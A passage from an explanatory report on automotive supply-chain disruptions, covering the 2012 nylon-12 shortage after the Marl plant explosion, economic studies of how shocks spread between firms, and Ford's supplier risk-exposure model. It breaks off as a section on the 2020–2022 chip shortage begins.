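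Supplies were already tight, partly because solar panel makers were using more nylon-12. Evonik planned another plant in Asia, but it would not be ready until the end of 2014. The explosion did little harm to Evonik as a whole. The company reported that its sales volumes fell by 2% in 2012, only partly because of the lost CDT, and described its performance that year as very good. A supplier in this position stands to lose far less than its customers, so it has less reason to pay for a spare plant.

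On 12 April, Bill Kozyra, the head of TI Automotive, a tier-1 supplier of fuel and brake lines, warned customers that some of their factories were at high risk of interruptions within weeks. A logistics company told Automotive Logistics that the supply chain held three to four weeks of stock. Evonik's new plant did not start until December and was due to ship its first nylon-12 in January 2013, according to ChemEurope's *Operating permit for CDT plant in Marl* (2012). The stock would have covered only about a tenth of the gap.

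### Approving substitutes in a month

On 17 April, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a non-profit body that sets shared standards for the industry, held an emergency meeting in Troy, Michigan. About 200 people came from eight carmakers and 50 suppliers. Sheffi (2023) notes that they came from every tier involved, including Evonik. Together they could add up the remaining stocks and capacity along the whole chain, which a carmaker would have struggled to do alone. Six committees then worked on stretching supplies, finding more producers and choosing replacement materials.

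PlasticsToday (2012) lists several candidate replacements that DuPont proposed, including other nylons, and Evonik offered a plant-based one. But a fuel line has to keep in polluting vapours and withstand fuels containing alcohol, and a brake line must not fail. In *Methodology for Developing and Validating*, Iombriller, Eiras and Souza (2012) describe how they validated nylon 6.10 for Brazilian trucks. They ran chemical, mechanical and thermal tests, plus ageing tests to simulate a vehicle's whole life. They also had to check the material's cost and how workers would handle and fit it on the assembly line.

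Carmakers normally approve materials separately, so a supplier with eight customers may have to prove a new material eight times. The committees instead wrote a single, shortened test plan. Eight vehicle makers, including Ford, General Motors, Honda and Volkswagen, backed a draft on 23 April. The final version for connectors and multi-layer tubes followed on 30 April, 30 days after the explosion, according to AIAG (2012). The plan for coatings on metal tubes was expected in mid-May.

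The group also found more CDT. Invista, an American company known for Stainmaster carpets, gave up its contractual claims on some production capacity so that more CDT could go to the car industry.

No carmaker appears to have stopped production for lack of nylon-12. Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen reported no cuts in mid-April, and by the end of the month Ford's finance chief told The Detroit Bureau that he expected no trouble. Sheffi and Lynn credit emergency engineering changes and hurried approvals with preventing shutdowns, and Sheffi's later account says that car production continued until the plant restarted. Some factories may have lost a shift, but a large loss of output would have been hard to miss. An AIAG director told Just Auto that some of the alternatives to nylon-12 were more expensive.

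### Did cooperation do more than foresight?

A year after the Tohoku earthquake, carmakers were more alert to distant suppliers. Three days after the earthquake, General Motors had identified 390 part numbers at risk, and the count rose for 11 weeks, to 5,850, although Sheffi and Lynn say GM's production did not suffer meaningfully. In 2012 the industry had a common test plan for most of the affected parts in less than half those 11 weeks. But the effects of losing a single chemical plant are much easier to trace than those of damage across half a region, so the faster response is only weak evidence that companies had learned to see further up their supply chains.

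There are signs that they had not. More than two weeks after the explosion, an official of the suppliers' association said in CHEManager's *Key Maker of Auto Resin May Be Out until Winter* (2012) that it might take another week or so to judge the effect on car output, partly because the supply chain was so complex. A company that knew its fuel lines depended on Marl could have started looking for nylon-12 on the day of the fire, 12 days before Kozyra's letter. With only three or four weeks of stock available, that would have helped a lot, though mostly by letting the company buy nylon-12 that slower buyers would otherwise have got.

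Some foresight did help, but it concerned materials rather than supply-chain mapping. The tight supply of CDT had been known for several years, according to *Maker Of Strategic Material May Be Down For Months* (Schmitt, 2012), and earlier shortages of nylon-12 had already led suppliers to work on alternatives. DuPont was already supplying Fiat with fuel lines made without CDT, so Sheffi and Lynn overstate the problem when they call nylon-12 the only qualified material. Without this earlier work, the committees would have had few alternatives worth testing, even if they had agreed on a test plan within a month.

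Cooperation after the explosion probably helped more than anyone's prior knowledge of the Marl plant, but it worked because substitutes were available. At Naka, outside helpers could only repair the plant, and carmakers still had to wait for its chips. Japanese suppliers had an easier time in 2012 simply because Japan had other nylon-12 producers.

The carmakers' success may also have come partly at the expense of other industries, since any CDT the carmakers secured was unavailable to other buyers. Solar panels, ski boots and cable ducts use nylon-12 too, and AIAG's director said many of the other industries had not managed a coordinated response.

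## How far shocks travel between firms: evidence from whole-economy data

Naka and Marl became famous because so much depended on them, so they are a poor guide to how far an ordinary stoppage spreads. Economists have tried to measure this by using records of hundreds of thousands of firms to compare those linked to a disaster area with those that were not. The 2011 earthquake is useful for this comparison because nobody expected it and the four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. The earthquake could harm most firms elsewhere only through their suppliers, their customers or the power cuts that followed.

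### Lost sales across Japan

*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) mapped supply links using data from a Japanese credit-reporting agency. Firms give the agency the names of up to 24 suppliers and 24 customers. The researchers combined these lists, so a large company's links also included the many partners that had named it. The average firm had about five suppliers and five or six customers.

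The official disaster area contained the headquarters of 20,861 firms. For every other firm, the researchers counted the links to the nearest of these. A direct customer was one link away, that customer's customers were two links away, and so on. They then compared the sales growth of firms at each distance with that of firms in the same prefecture and industry at least five links away. They left out firms in the four worst-hit prefectures, where the earthquake might have damaged a firm's own buildings or roads.

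| Links from a disaster-area firm | Lost sales growth, customers' side (percentage points) | Lost sales growth, suppliers' side (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Among customers, the damage faded slowly with distance from the damaged supplier. Firms four links away would rarely know that supplier's name, but they still lost more than half as much growth as its direct customers.

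Power cuts alone are unlikely to explain the pattern, because direct customers in western Japan lost 4.3 points even though the region has a separate grid and was barely affected by the cuts. Some companies might also have had their headquarters in a city such as Osaka but owned a damaged factory in the north-east. When the researchers kept only firms with a single plant, the loss for direct customers shrank to 2.3 points. They found no effect when they shuffled the supply links at random, which is what we would expect if the damage spread through the real links.

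The estimated effect on customers changed as the study developed. In an early version, Carvalho, Nirei and Saito found a negative effect on firms with suppliers in the affected area, but it was not statistically significant. The direction of the published result is more trustworthy than its exact size.

A loss of two or three points is also small for a single firm, whose sales growth typically varies by roughly ten times as much from year to year. The loss matters nationally because so many firms were affected. Using an economic model, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster cut Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Growth had averaged 0.6% over the previous decade. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the model gives a loss of 0.21 points. These national figures are less certain than the comparisons between firms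 because they depend on assumptions, such as that every firm in the area lost about a third of its capital.

### American factories without Japanese parts

Yearly sales figures can hide a stoppage of a few weeks. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, used monthly US customs records to follow the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies. Parts and materials from Japan made up about 22% of these subsidiaries' input costs, compared with 1% at other firms. The researchers compared the subsidiaries with other multinationals in the United States, weighted to match in size and industry, few of which relied heavily on Japanese inputs.

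The subsidiaries' imports of parts and materials fell to about half their normal level, and their output immediately fell by about the same proportion. They apparently had neither enough stock to maintain output nor another source of supply.

The researchers lacked monthly output figures for most firms, so they used exports to Canada and Mexico instead, assuming that each firm exports a steady share of its output. By this measure, output in May 2011 was 53% below normal. The car industry does publish monthly production figures, and they show Japanese-owned plants in North America 59% below trend that month, so the substitute measure seems to have worked well.

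Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written ω. Suppose an input normally accounts for a share *s* of costs, only a fraction *m* of it arrives, and the firm has its usual amount of everything else. In the standard model, then,

$$\frac{\text{output}}{\text{normal output}} = \left[s\,m^{\frac{\omega-1}{\omega}} + (1-s)\right]^{\frac{\omega}{\omega-1}}$$

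If half of an input worth 20% of costs fails to arrive, output falls by about 13% when ω is close to 1, 29% when ω is 0.2, and 47% when ω is 0.03. As ω approaches zero, the loss approaches 50%, because the scarcest input then limits output, as it does with piston rings.

Boehm and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.2 between Japanese and other materials at the subsidiaries, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's own labour and equipment. With only 105 subsidiaries, the uncertainty ranges are wide, reaching 0.43 for the first estimate and 0.67 for the second. For other multinationals that used Japanese materials, the estimate between materials was 0.62. The difference may come from the kind of parts, since 86% of the subsidiaries' imported inputs came from within their own corporate groups and many were probably made to order. It could also partly reflect other trouble at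 the Japanese parent companies. The researchers could not fully separate the two explanations, because the data included hardly any Japanese subsidiaries that used few Japanese parts or other firms that used many.

Carvalho and colleagues estimate that, over a full year, the elasticity between inputs from different suppliers is 1.18. In the example above, that would reduce the loss from 29% to 12%. Although the two studies cover different firms and define inputs differently, the contrast is consistent with buyers being able to replace a supplier within a year but not within weeks. A few months of stock may therefore be worth far more than its price, because it lets the buyer keep going until substitutes become available.

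### Why specific inputs matter

It is hard to tell from a single earthquake which kinds of supplier pass on the most damage, so *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) studied 41 large natural disasters in the United States, from the eruption of Mount St Helens in 1980 to the Colorado floods of 2013. The paper identified supply links from the disclosures of publicly traded American companies, which must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales.

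Barrot and Sauvagnat found that after a disaster struck a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. They excluded customers with headquarters within 300 miles of the supplier, since the same disaster might have hit both. They found no effect when the two firms had traded in other years but were not trading when the disaster struck. Customers' sales did not later rise above normal to make up for this, so customers seem to have lost these sales for good. For every dollar of sales that the damaged suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40.

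The losses were significant only when the supplier's product was specific, meaning hard to get elsewhere. The researchers measured specificity in three ways: whether the supplier's industry makes goods not sold on an organised exchange, how much the supplier spends on research relative to its sales, and how many patents it has. These measures are rough. Naka's microcontrollers, for example, were hard to replace largely because of the customers' own software and line certification, neither of which would appear in Renesas's patent count.

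When a specific supplier stopped, its customer's other suppliers also lost sales, just as seat makers lose orders when a carmaker runs out of microcontrollers. Dual sourcing of seats does not protect the seat makers from this loss.

These averages probably understate the effect a hub can have, and the American data may omit many hubs. A plant that sells equal amounts to 20 customers gets 5% of its sales from each, so its owner doesn't have to name any of them. The records will therefore include a supplier that depends on one big customer but may miss one that many customers depend on.

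### Scoring every firm in Hungary

*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2022) looks for individual hubs by calculating, for each of 91,595 Hungarian firms, the share of the supply network's total output that the firm's failure would put at risk. The paper calls this share the economic systemic risk index. It reconstructs the 2017 network from value added tax records, which list payments between companies.

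The calculation starts by giving each firm a single product, based on its industry code, and a simple rule for how its output depends on its inputs. For farms, factories, builders and other physical producers, all physical inputs are essential, so the scarcest one limits output. Services are non-essential to these firms, so a shortage of them reduces output only in proportion to the share of purchases that services make up. Trading and service companies have no essential inputs.

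The researchers then set one firm's output to zero and work out how much of each input its customers can still get. For firm *i* and an essential input *k*,

$$\text{available fraction of } k = 1 - \sum_{j \text{ supplies } k} \sigma_j\,\Lambda_{ji}\,(1-h_j)$$

Here *h*ⱼ is the fraction of normal output that supplier *j* still produces, and Λⱼᵢ is the share of firm *i*'s supply of the input that comes from *j*. The factor σⱼ measures how hard the supplier is to replace. It equals the supplier's normal sales divided by its whole industry's remaining output, capped at 1. If a failed firm had 10% of its market, σ is 10/90, or 0.11, and its customers lose only 11% of what it used to deliver. If it had half the market or more, σ is 1 and its customers lose all of what it used to deliver.

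Customers that cut production pass the shortage on to their own customers. In a separate calculation, the failed firm's suppliers lose the share of their sales that went to it, and their suppliers lose sales in turn. The researchers repeat both calculations until output hardly changes, then take the lower of the two results for each firm. If firm *i* has sales *s*ᵢ and ends up producing a fraction *h*ᵢ of its normal output, the index for the failed firm is

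$$\text{index} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,(1-h_i)}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Extreme scores are confined to 32 firms, or 0.035% of the total, and each puts about 23% of output at risk. Another 133 score above 1%, and the median firm scores less than two millionths. The 32 firms include energy companies and makers of chemicals, electronics and vehicles, though privacy rules prevent naming them. The largest of the 32 is roughly 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

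These firms have nearly equal scores because each firm's failure would bring down largely the same 23% of output. About two thirds of them depend on one another so closely that if one fails, the rest stop. The others, many of them small, supply this group with something essential.

### How a small firm can outscore a large one

Suppose an economy has four firms with total sales of 100. A chemical maker with sales of 1 supplies a parts maker with sales of 9, which supplies a carmaker with sales of 50. A furniture maker with sales of 40 has no links to the others. Each firm is the only one in its industry, and the chemical and the parts are essential inputs.

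If the furniture maker fails, the economy loses 40, so its index is 0.40. If the chemical maker fails, the parts maker and the carmaker stop as well, so the economy loses 1 + 9 + 50 = 60 and the index is 0.60. The chemical maker scores one and a half times as high as a firm 40 times its size. The carmaker also scores 0.60, because its failure leaves the chemical maker and the parts maker without customers.

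If a second chemical maker enters with sales of 3, none of them to the parts maker, the original chemical maker's σ drops from 1 to 1/3. Its failure then cuts the output of the parts maker and the carmaker by only a third each. The loss is 1 + 3 + 16.7 = 20.7 out of total sales of 103, and the index falls to 0.20. But the parts maker still buys all its chemical from the original firm, and nobody has checked whether the second firm's product would work. If qualifying that product took a year, the true short-term loss would be 60 out of 103, nearly three times the calculated loss.

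### How much depends on the assumptions

Diem and colleagues tested other assumptions, and the number of extreme firms changed much more than the output each put at risk.

| Assumption | Firms with extreme scores | Output each puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 32 | 23% |
| Services essential to physical producers too | 47 | 23% |
| Every input essential to every firm | 66 | 42% |
| Main version, but no supplier replaceable | 743 | 30% |
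| Every input essential, no supplier replaceable | 8,079 | 53% |

The finding that a few firms matter enormously depends on some inputs being essential, an assumption that the cases from 2011 and 2012 support. If every input were non-essential, no such group of firms would appear. Which firms belong to the group is much less certain, because ignoring replaceability makes the list 23 times as long.

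Market share is a weak measure of how replaceable a firm is. In the study's data, two randomly chosen firms in the electronic components industry code have a 56% chance of sharing no input industry and an 85% chance of sharing no customer industry. Firms that differ this much are unlikely to make interchangeable products, yet the index treats them as substitutes. A company with 2% of electronics sales and a monopoly on one vital chip would have a σ of only 0.02. The method can therefore miss the kind of small specialist that surprised carmakers in 2011.

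The tax records show that one company paid another, but not which part it bought or which factory made it. They also leave out foreign suppliers, a serious gap in a small economy that trades as much as Hungary's. They would miss a Hungarian car plant's dependence on Naka, and they could make a Hungarian monopolist look irreplaceable even if imports could take its place.

Scores can also change quickly. Of the 32 extreme firms in 2016, only 20 were still in the group in 2017. Some small firms went from negligible to extreme scores or back within the year, possibly because one important customer added or dropped a supplier.

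Diem and colleagues present the index as a way to rank firms and warn against using it to forecast lost output. It doesn't account for time, so the 23% applies only while the failed firm stays closed and nobody finds a substitute. A two-week stoppage that cut output by 23% throughout would reduce a year's production by about 0.9% (23% × 2/52), and stocks would make the loss smaller still. Monthly and yearly figures also differed widely in Japan. Carvalho and colleagues report that industrial production fell by 13.4% in April 2011, while the estimated reduction in growth over the year was under half a percentage point.

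### Links that help firms recover

Links that spread damage between firms can also speed recovery. Todo, Nakajima and Matous (2015), in *How Do Supply Chain Networks Affect the Resilience of Firms to Natural Disasters?*, studied firms in the area hit by the 2011 earthquake. Those with more partners outside the area resumed production sooner, and those with more partners within it had better sales in the medium term. The researchers conclude that the benefits of a wide network often outweighed the extra exposure, because partners sent help and surviving firms could replace damaged ones.

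This is compatible with the losses Carvalho and colleagues measured, because they looked at firms outside the disaster area. The repair of Naka fits both results. Carmakers far from the earthquake lost production because they were connected to the plant, and their connection also led to it reopening sooner. In their early work, Carvalho and colleagues also found that firms with partners in the affected area tended to form new trading relationships. However, some of the apparent benefit of a wide network may arise because well-connected firms are better run or more worth rescuing.

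If both effects are real, a buyer should care more about which links it has than how many. Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner (2026), in *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring*, test by computer whether swapping suppliers and customers between firms could lower the risk to the whole economy. They use parts of the Ecuadorian and Hungarian networks, because recalculating the index for a whole country after every swap would take too long. For Hungary, they know only whether a link exists, not its size. According to the 2025 version of the study, companies had to report only payments with more than 1 million forints of tax, about $3,500. At Hungary's standard tax rate of 27%, that leaves out purchases below about $13,000, which could include a year's supply of a cheap but essential ingredient.

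Zelbi and colleagues judge each new arrangement by the risk index, so they explore what the index implies but do not test it against a real disruption. The index also does not measure the help that partners give after a disaster by sending engineers or lending machines. An arrangement with a lower risk score could therefore take longer to recover if it replaced long-standing partners with firms that had never worked together.

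## Ford's method for ranking suppliers without knowing the lower tiers

The Hungarian risk index relied on tax records covering tens of thousands of firms. A carmaker has no such records for its lower tiers, but it knows which parts go into its cars, how many it has in stock and how much it earns on each car. Ford used this information to rank its suppliers after the 2011 floods in Thailand hit one of its tier-2 suppliers and forced Ford to stop worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines.

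*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes the method, which academics led by David Simchi-Levi of MIT developed with Ford over three years. Ford had 1,400 tier-1 suppliers with 4,400 factories between them, and was up to ten tiers away from its raw materials. Its managers estimated that a conventional risk analysis of the tier-1 factories alone would take two or three years and be out of date by the time they finished.

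### Leaving out the chance of failure

A conventional analysis multiplies the damage from an event by its probability, but the probability of a rare event is mostly guesswork. If nobody can say whether a factory floods once a century or once a millennium, the expected loss could be wrong by a factor of ten.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues calculate how much Ford would lose from a shutdown at each site, without considering how likely the shutdown is. They argue that the loss usually depends on how long the site is closed, whatever the cause, and that the same remedies often work for different causes. Extra stock, for example, helps as much after a fire as after a flood.

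Ford could begin without a map of its lower tiers because its loss from a stopped tier-1 factory depends on how long the factory is stopped, not on the cause. An eight-week stoppage does the same damage whether it results from a flood at an unknown tier-3 plant or a fire at the tier-1 factory itself. Ford can therefore rank its tier-1 sites, then ask only the most important ones about their sources, whereas Toyota set out to map its lower tiers directly.

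### Stopping one site at a time

The method needs an estimate of each site's time to recover, which is how long the site would take to return to full function after a disruption. The estimates come from past experience and from surveys of suppliers or of Ford's own buyers. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Set one site's output to zero for its time to recover.
2. Find the response that leaves Ford with the smallest loss, by using up stock, buying more from other suppliers and choosing which assembly lines to idle.
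3. Record the loss that remains, in cars, sales or profit.
4. Restore the site and repeat with the next one.

Dividing each site's potential loss by the largest one gives a risk exposure index between 0 and 1. In an example from a talk of the same title by Schmidt, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, the largest potential loss is $2.5 billion, so a site with a potential loss of $400 million scores 0.16.

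The second step is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even when it has thousands of variables. Slightly simplified, with each car model built at only one plant, it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_{j} f_j\, l_j \\
\text{subject to}\quad & l_j \ge d_j t - u_j && \text{for each car model } j \\
& u_j \le \frac{1}{r_{kj}} \sum_{i \text{ of type } k} y_{ij} && \text{for each part type } k \text{ that } j \text{ needs} \\
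& \sum_{j} y_{ij} \le u_i + s_i && \text{for each part } i \\
& \sum_{i \text{ made at } \alpha} u_i \le c_\alpha t && \text{for each factory } \alpha \\
& u_i = 0 && \text{for everything the stopped site makes}
\end{aligned}
$$

with no quantity below zero. Here *t* is the stopped site's time to recover in weeks. Ford earns *f*ⱼ on each car of model *j*, customers want *d*ⱼ of them a week, and *l*ⱼ is the number that Ford fails to supply. The letter *u* stands for the output of a part or car during the stoppage, *s* for the stock of a part, *y*ᵢⱼ for the quantity of part *i* that goes into product *j*, and *r*ₖⱼ for how many parts of type *k* one unit of *j* needs. Each factory can make *c* units a week.

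Ford chooses what to build and where to send its parts to lose as little profit as possible. The scarcest part limits the output of each car, as with the piston rings. Nobody can use more of a part than is in stock or in production, and no factory can exceed its capacity.

The calculation assumes the best possible response, with no delay or cost in rerouting parts, so a real stoppage could be more expensive. But it also counts every car not supplied during the stoppage as lost, although a plant with spare capacity might build some of them later.

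### A cheap sensor and a $120 million loss

Suppose every car of one model needs a sensor from a single supplier. Ford builds 10,000 of these cars a week and earns $2,000 on each. It has two weeks' stock of the sensor, and the supplier would need eight weeks to recover. With no alternative source, the linear programme reduces to

$$
\text{loss} = \$2{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times (8 - 2) = \$120 \text{ million}
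$$

The price of the sensor appears nowhere in this calculation. Ford loses $120 million whether the sensor costs $1 or $100.

The price does affect the cost of protection. Six more weeks of stock means 60,000 sensors. At $1 each, with the same 10% yearly holding cost as in the Naka example, the extra stock costs $6,000 a year and is worth having even if the stoppage happens only once in 20,000 years. At $100 each, it costs $600,000 a year and is worth having only if the stoppage happens at least once in 200 years. Ignoring the probability of a stoppage is therefore easy to defend for very cheap parts, because almost any plausible figure leads to the same decision, but somebody still has to estimate it for expensive parts.

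### Time to survive

The eight-week recovery time is the weak point in this calculation. In The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain* (2015), Simchi-Levi writes that suppliers tend to be optimistic about their recovery times because they know a manufacturer won't accept a long one. If the sensor maker promised to recover in two weeks, the calculated loss from a shutdown there would be zero, and Ford would have no reason to look at it again.

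The researchers therefore added a measure called time to survive, the longest time that Ford could keep meeting demand after a site stopped. They calculate it by keeping the same limits as before, requiring every *l*ⱼ to be zero, and finding the largest possible *t*. For the sensor, it is two weeks. This figure depends only on stocks, capacity and other sources of supply, so the supplier's promise does not affect it.

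By this reasoning, a site is safe if its time to survive is longer than its time to recover. If Ford could survive for a year without a site, a 30% error in the estimated recovery time rarely matters. For the sensor, the same error in either direction would put the loss between $72 million and $168 million, so Ford should examine the supplier's estimate closely. Many of Ford's suppliers had survival times of less than a week. Others had more than 50 weeks, often because of large stocks, and Simchi-Levi suggests that Ford could halve some of these stocks at little risk.

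Time to survive shows which recovery times to check, but it cannot correct them. A supplier may honestly give a wrong recovery time if it considers only damage to its own factory. A maker of engine controls could have had an undamaged factory in March 2011 and still have waited until August for chips from Naka. Some repairs take a long time. Novelis's aluminium plant in Oswego, New York, which supplies Ford's F-150 pickup, took nine months to restart after two fires in late 2025, according to Lemonde (2026), in *Novelis redémarre la production de son usine d'aluminium de New York*.

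After a real disruption, Ford has to allocate its stock before it knows how long the stoppage will last. Suppose a pickup that earns $3,000 and a small car that earns $1,000 use the same part, Ford builds 10,000 of each a week, and it has 20,000 parts left. If Ford keeps both lines running, it loses nothing in a one-week stoppage but $40 million in a two-week one. If it saves all the parts for the pickup, it loses $10 million in one week and $20 million in two. Because the better plan depends on the duration, Simchi-Levi and colleagues let managers rank the possible durations by importance. Their procedure finds the best plans for the most important duration, then uses the next most important to choose among them.

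### What Ford found

For Ford's North American assembly plants, the model covered 4,534 sites. Stopping any one of 2,773 sites (61%) would have had no effect on car production at the time of the analysis. Another 408 (9%) had a very high impact, and the remaining 1,353 fell in between. Ford masked the data before publication, so the general pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

The article's text puts the number of sites with some impact at 2,600, but its chart allows for at most 1,761. The larger number may come from another run of the model. The article also uses it when stating that 1,500 of the sites were new to Ford's monitoring programme, so that figure is uncertain too.

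Among the sites with a very high impact, the profit at risk did not correlate with how much Ford spent there. MIT News reported in December 2013 that about 2% of tier-1 firms could cause a very large loss of profit, and that all of these firms supplied relatively cheap components. In MIT News' *Companies use MIT research to identify and respond to supply chain risks* (2022), Simchi-Levi said that the biggest risks tended to come from tiny suppliers of parts costing about ten cents.

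The lack of correlation is partly built into the model, which assumes that a missing fastener stops a car just as a missing engine does. Spending could still have been a good guide if, for instance, expensive parts had tended to have longer recovery times or smaller stocks. One likely reason cheap parts caused some of the largest losses is that several car models can share them, whereas a seat usually fits only one. If three car lines like the one in the example used the same sensor, its supplier's failure would cost $360 million.

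A later simulation of the world car industry also suggests that the volume a customer buys matters less than whether it can find a substitute. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (Rolf, Inoue and Lang, 2026) reports that about 30% of customers failed after losing a product with very few alternative makers, compared with 4% for products with the most. The share of a customer's supplies that came from the failed firm made little difference. These results depend on the simulation's rules for finding a new supplier, and the researchers had to estimate which product was supplied in 94% of the links between firms.

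The Ford model calculated a high exposure for a cheap sensor that Ford got from only two sites worldwide. Purchasing staff had given the sensor little attention because Ford spent so little on it. In response to the result, they accepted that the supply was too concentrated and drew up a plan to reduce the risk.

Such parts are hard to protect except by holding stock, which conflicts with Ford's policy of keeping stocks low. A small customer cannot easily make a supplier open a second factory, and there may be few other suppliers. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest redesigning products around standard components, so that Ford buys more from the same supplier and has more power to demand a second site. But Ford would depend on that supplier even more until the second site opened.

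There is little evidence of how much money the method has saved. The published results list exposures that Ford discovered but do not compare the predictions with a later stoppage. Five of the article's nine authors worked for Ford, and an alliance between Ford and MIT funded the work. Other companies have adopted the two measures. Annette Clayton, the head of Schneider Electric's North American business, told MIT News that her company had increased its stocks where the time to recover exceeded the time to survive.

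### When a score of zero is wrong

The 2,773 sites with no impact in the Ford analysis may still pose a risk, because the model stopped only one site at a time. Gao, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Disruption risk mitigation in supply chains* that this approach offers no insight when several sites fail together.

The following example is inferred from the model, not reported by Ford. Suppose Ford buys the sensor from two tier-1 sites. Each normally supplies 5,000 a week but could make 10,000. If either stops, the other doubles its output and Ford loses nothing, so both score zero. Each site's time to survive is unlimited because Ford can carry on indefinitely without it. Now suppose both use a chip from the same plant, and a fire at that plant stops both sites for eight weeks. Ford has two weeks' stock and loses $120 million.

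| What stops | Loss over eight weeks |
|---|---|
| First sensor site | $0 |
| Second sensor site | $0 |
| Both, because their chip plant stops | $120 million |

A single-sourced sensor would have appeared near the top of Ford's list. Adding a second tier-1 supplier would have removed that warning, but Ford would still have depended on the same lower-tier source. Nobody has published how many of the 2,773 zeros are false in this way, but Toyota and Honda had the same problem with Naka. MIT News cites the 2012 explosion at Marl in support of Simchi-Levi's method, but the method could easily have missed that plant because rival makers of nylon-12 depended on it.

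Joint failures are also common in the simulation by Rolf and colleagues. When they modelled a regional shock based on the 2011 earthquake, 34% of the knock-on failures followed the loss of two or more suppliers, compared with 21% when the initial failures were random. These figures don't measure false zeros directly, because the lost suppliers did not necessarily make the same part. Failed firms also never reopen in the simulation.

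The Ford model can simulate several sites stopping at once, but someone has to choose which ones. Trying every pair of 4,534 sites would take about 10 million runs, and every group of three about 15.5 billion. Even with enough computing power, Ford would learn which combinations are expensive but not which are likely. To simulate a fire at the chip plant, Ford would have to know that both sensor makers buy from it.

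Later methods run into the same difficulty. Gao and colleagues reintroduce probabilities and plan stocks for the worst outcomes, including joint failures, but their method needs estimates of how likely sites are to fail together. *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience* (2025) starts from a large loss and searches for combinations of disruptions, which may each be small, that could produce it, but the search can find a shared plant only if that plant is in the model.

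Ford could at least narrow the search for shared sources by using its model to stop all of a part's suppliers at once, which requires no knowledge of the lower tiers. This would rank risk poorly, because almost every essential part with a small stock would show a large loss. But it would give Ford a list of parts for which a shared source would be disastrous, and Ford could ask the suppliers of those parts which plants they buy from. Some may not answer, as the Pentagon's logistics agency found.

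## The 2020–2022 chip shortage and Toyota's supplier database

The Ford model simulated stopping one site at a time while every other plant kept running. In the shortage that began in late 2020, almost every supplier of car chips ran short at once, and the world's carmakers had lost production of about 13 million vehicles by mid-2023. Toyota had spent the previous decade mapping the lower tiers of its supply chain and making suppliers hold extra chips. It kept most of its lines running for months after its rivals began stopping theirs, so its experience is the closest thing to a test of how much a better supply map helps.

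### How carmakers lost their place in the queue

A carmaker typically buys a brake or engine controller from a tier-1 firm such as Bosch or Continental, which buys the chips from a company such as NXP or Infineon. NXP and Infineon make some of their own chips, but SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication, reports that they get a significant portion from TSMC of Taiwan and other foundries. This makes the foundries tier-3 suppliers to the carmaker. Foundries also do much less business in car chips than in chips for consumer electronics.

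When the pandemic cut car sales in the first half of 2020, parts makers used to just-in-time production cancelled planned orders with the foundries because they feared a build-up of stock. The foundries gave the capacity to electronics makers, since people working from home were buying computers and other devices. In the third quarter, according to the South China Morning Post, one foundry told all its customers that it expected demand to rebound and that it might be time to order more. Its car-industry customers were the last to ask for more capacity. TSMC gave a similar account in EE Times, saying that car customers cut their demand in the third quarter and returned in the fourth. Over 2020 as a whole, according to McKinsey's analysis, the car industry's demand for chips was about 15 percentage points below a pre-pandemic estimate.

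When the orders came back, the production lines were already full. Chip plants ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, a survey with more than 150 responses. Running above 90% is very high for machinery that needs regular maintenance.

Most of the missing chips were old designs. Chipmakers name each generation of production process by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. TSMC reported shortages at 40 and 55 nanometres, and the Department of Commerce found them in microcontrollers made at 40 to 250 nanometres. The most advanced phone chips of the time were made at 5 nanometres. Chipmakers could not quickly add capacity for the older processes carmakers relied on, because most new investment goes into advanced processes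 and chipmakers had trouble buying equipment for older ones even before 2020.

Chipmakers told the Indianapolis Business Journal that carmakers' preference for low inventories had made planning difficult, while carmakers complained that chipmakers favoured consumer electronics. Both complaints seem fair, although foundries had little reason to keep lines idle for customers who had just cancelled their orders.

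### Two fires and a cold snap

Two fires and a cold snap then cut chip production when supply was already short. In October 2020 a fire closed Asahi Kasei Microdevices' plant at Nobeoka in southern Japan, which made audio and sensor chips. In February 2021 a cold snap in Texas shut several chip factories. On 19 March a fire broke out at Renesas's Naka plant, which the 2011 earthquake had shut down.

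The fire at Naka closed a line that processed 300-millimetre wafers. About two thirds of the line served the car industry, according to Argus Media's *Chip plant closure pressures Japanese car output*. Renesas aimed to restart it within a month but struggled to make replacement chips elsewhere because demand was already high. *How Toyota kept making cars when the chips were down* (Barrett, 2021) reports that the fire destroyed $156 million worth of production and that the plant returned to full production only at the end of June.

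Barclays estimated that the plant made about 6% of the world's automotive chips, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Losing all of that output for 100 days would have cut a year's world supply by about 1.6% (6% × 100/365). A proportional cut in car production would be about 1.3 million vehicles, or 14% of the production lost in 2021. The real effect could have been larger, because one missing chip can stop a car from being finished, or smaller, because part of the plant kept running. But even if the true figure was twice as high, most of the shortage had other causes.

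### How many vehicles were lost

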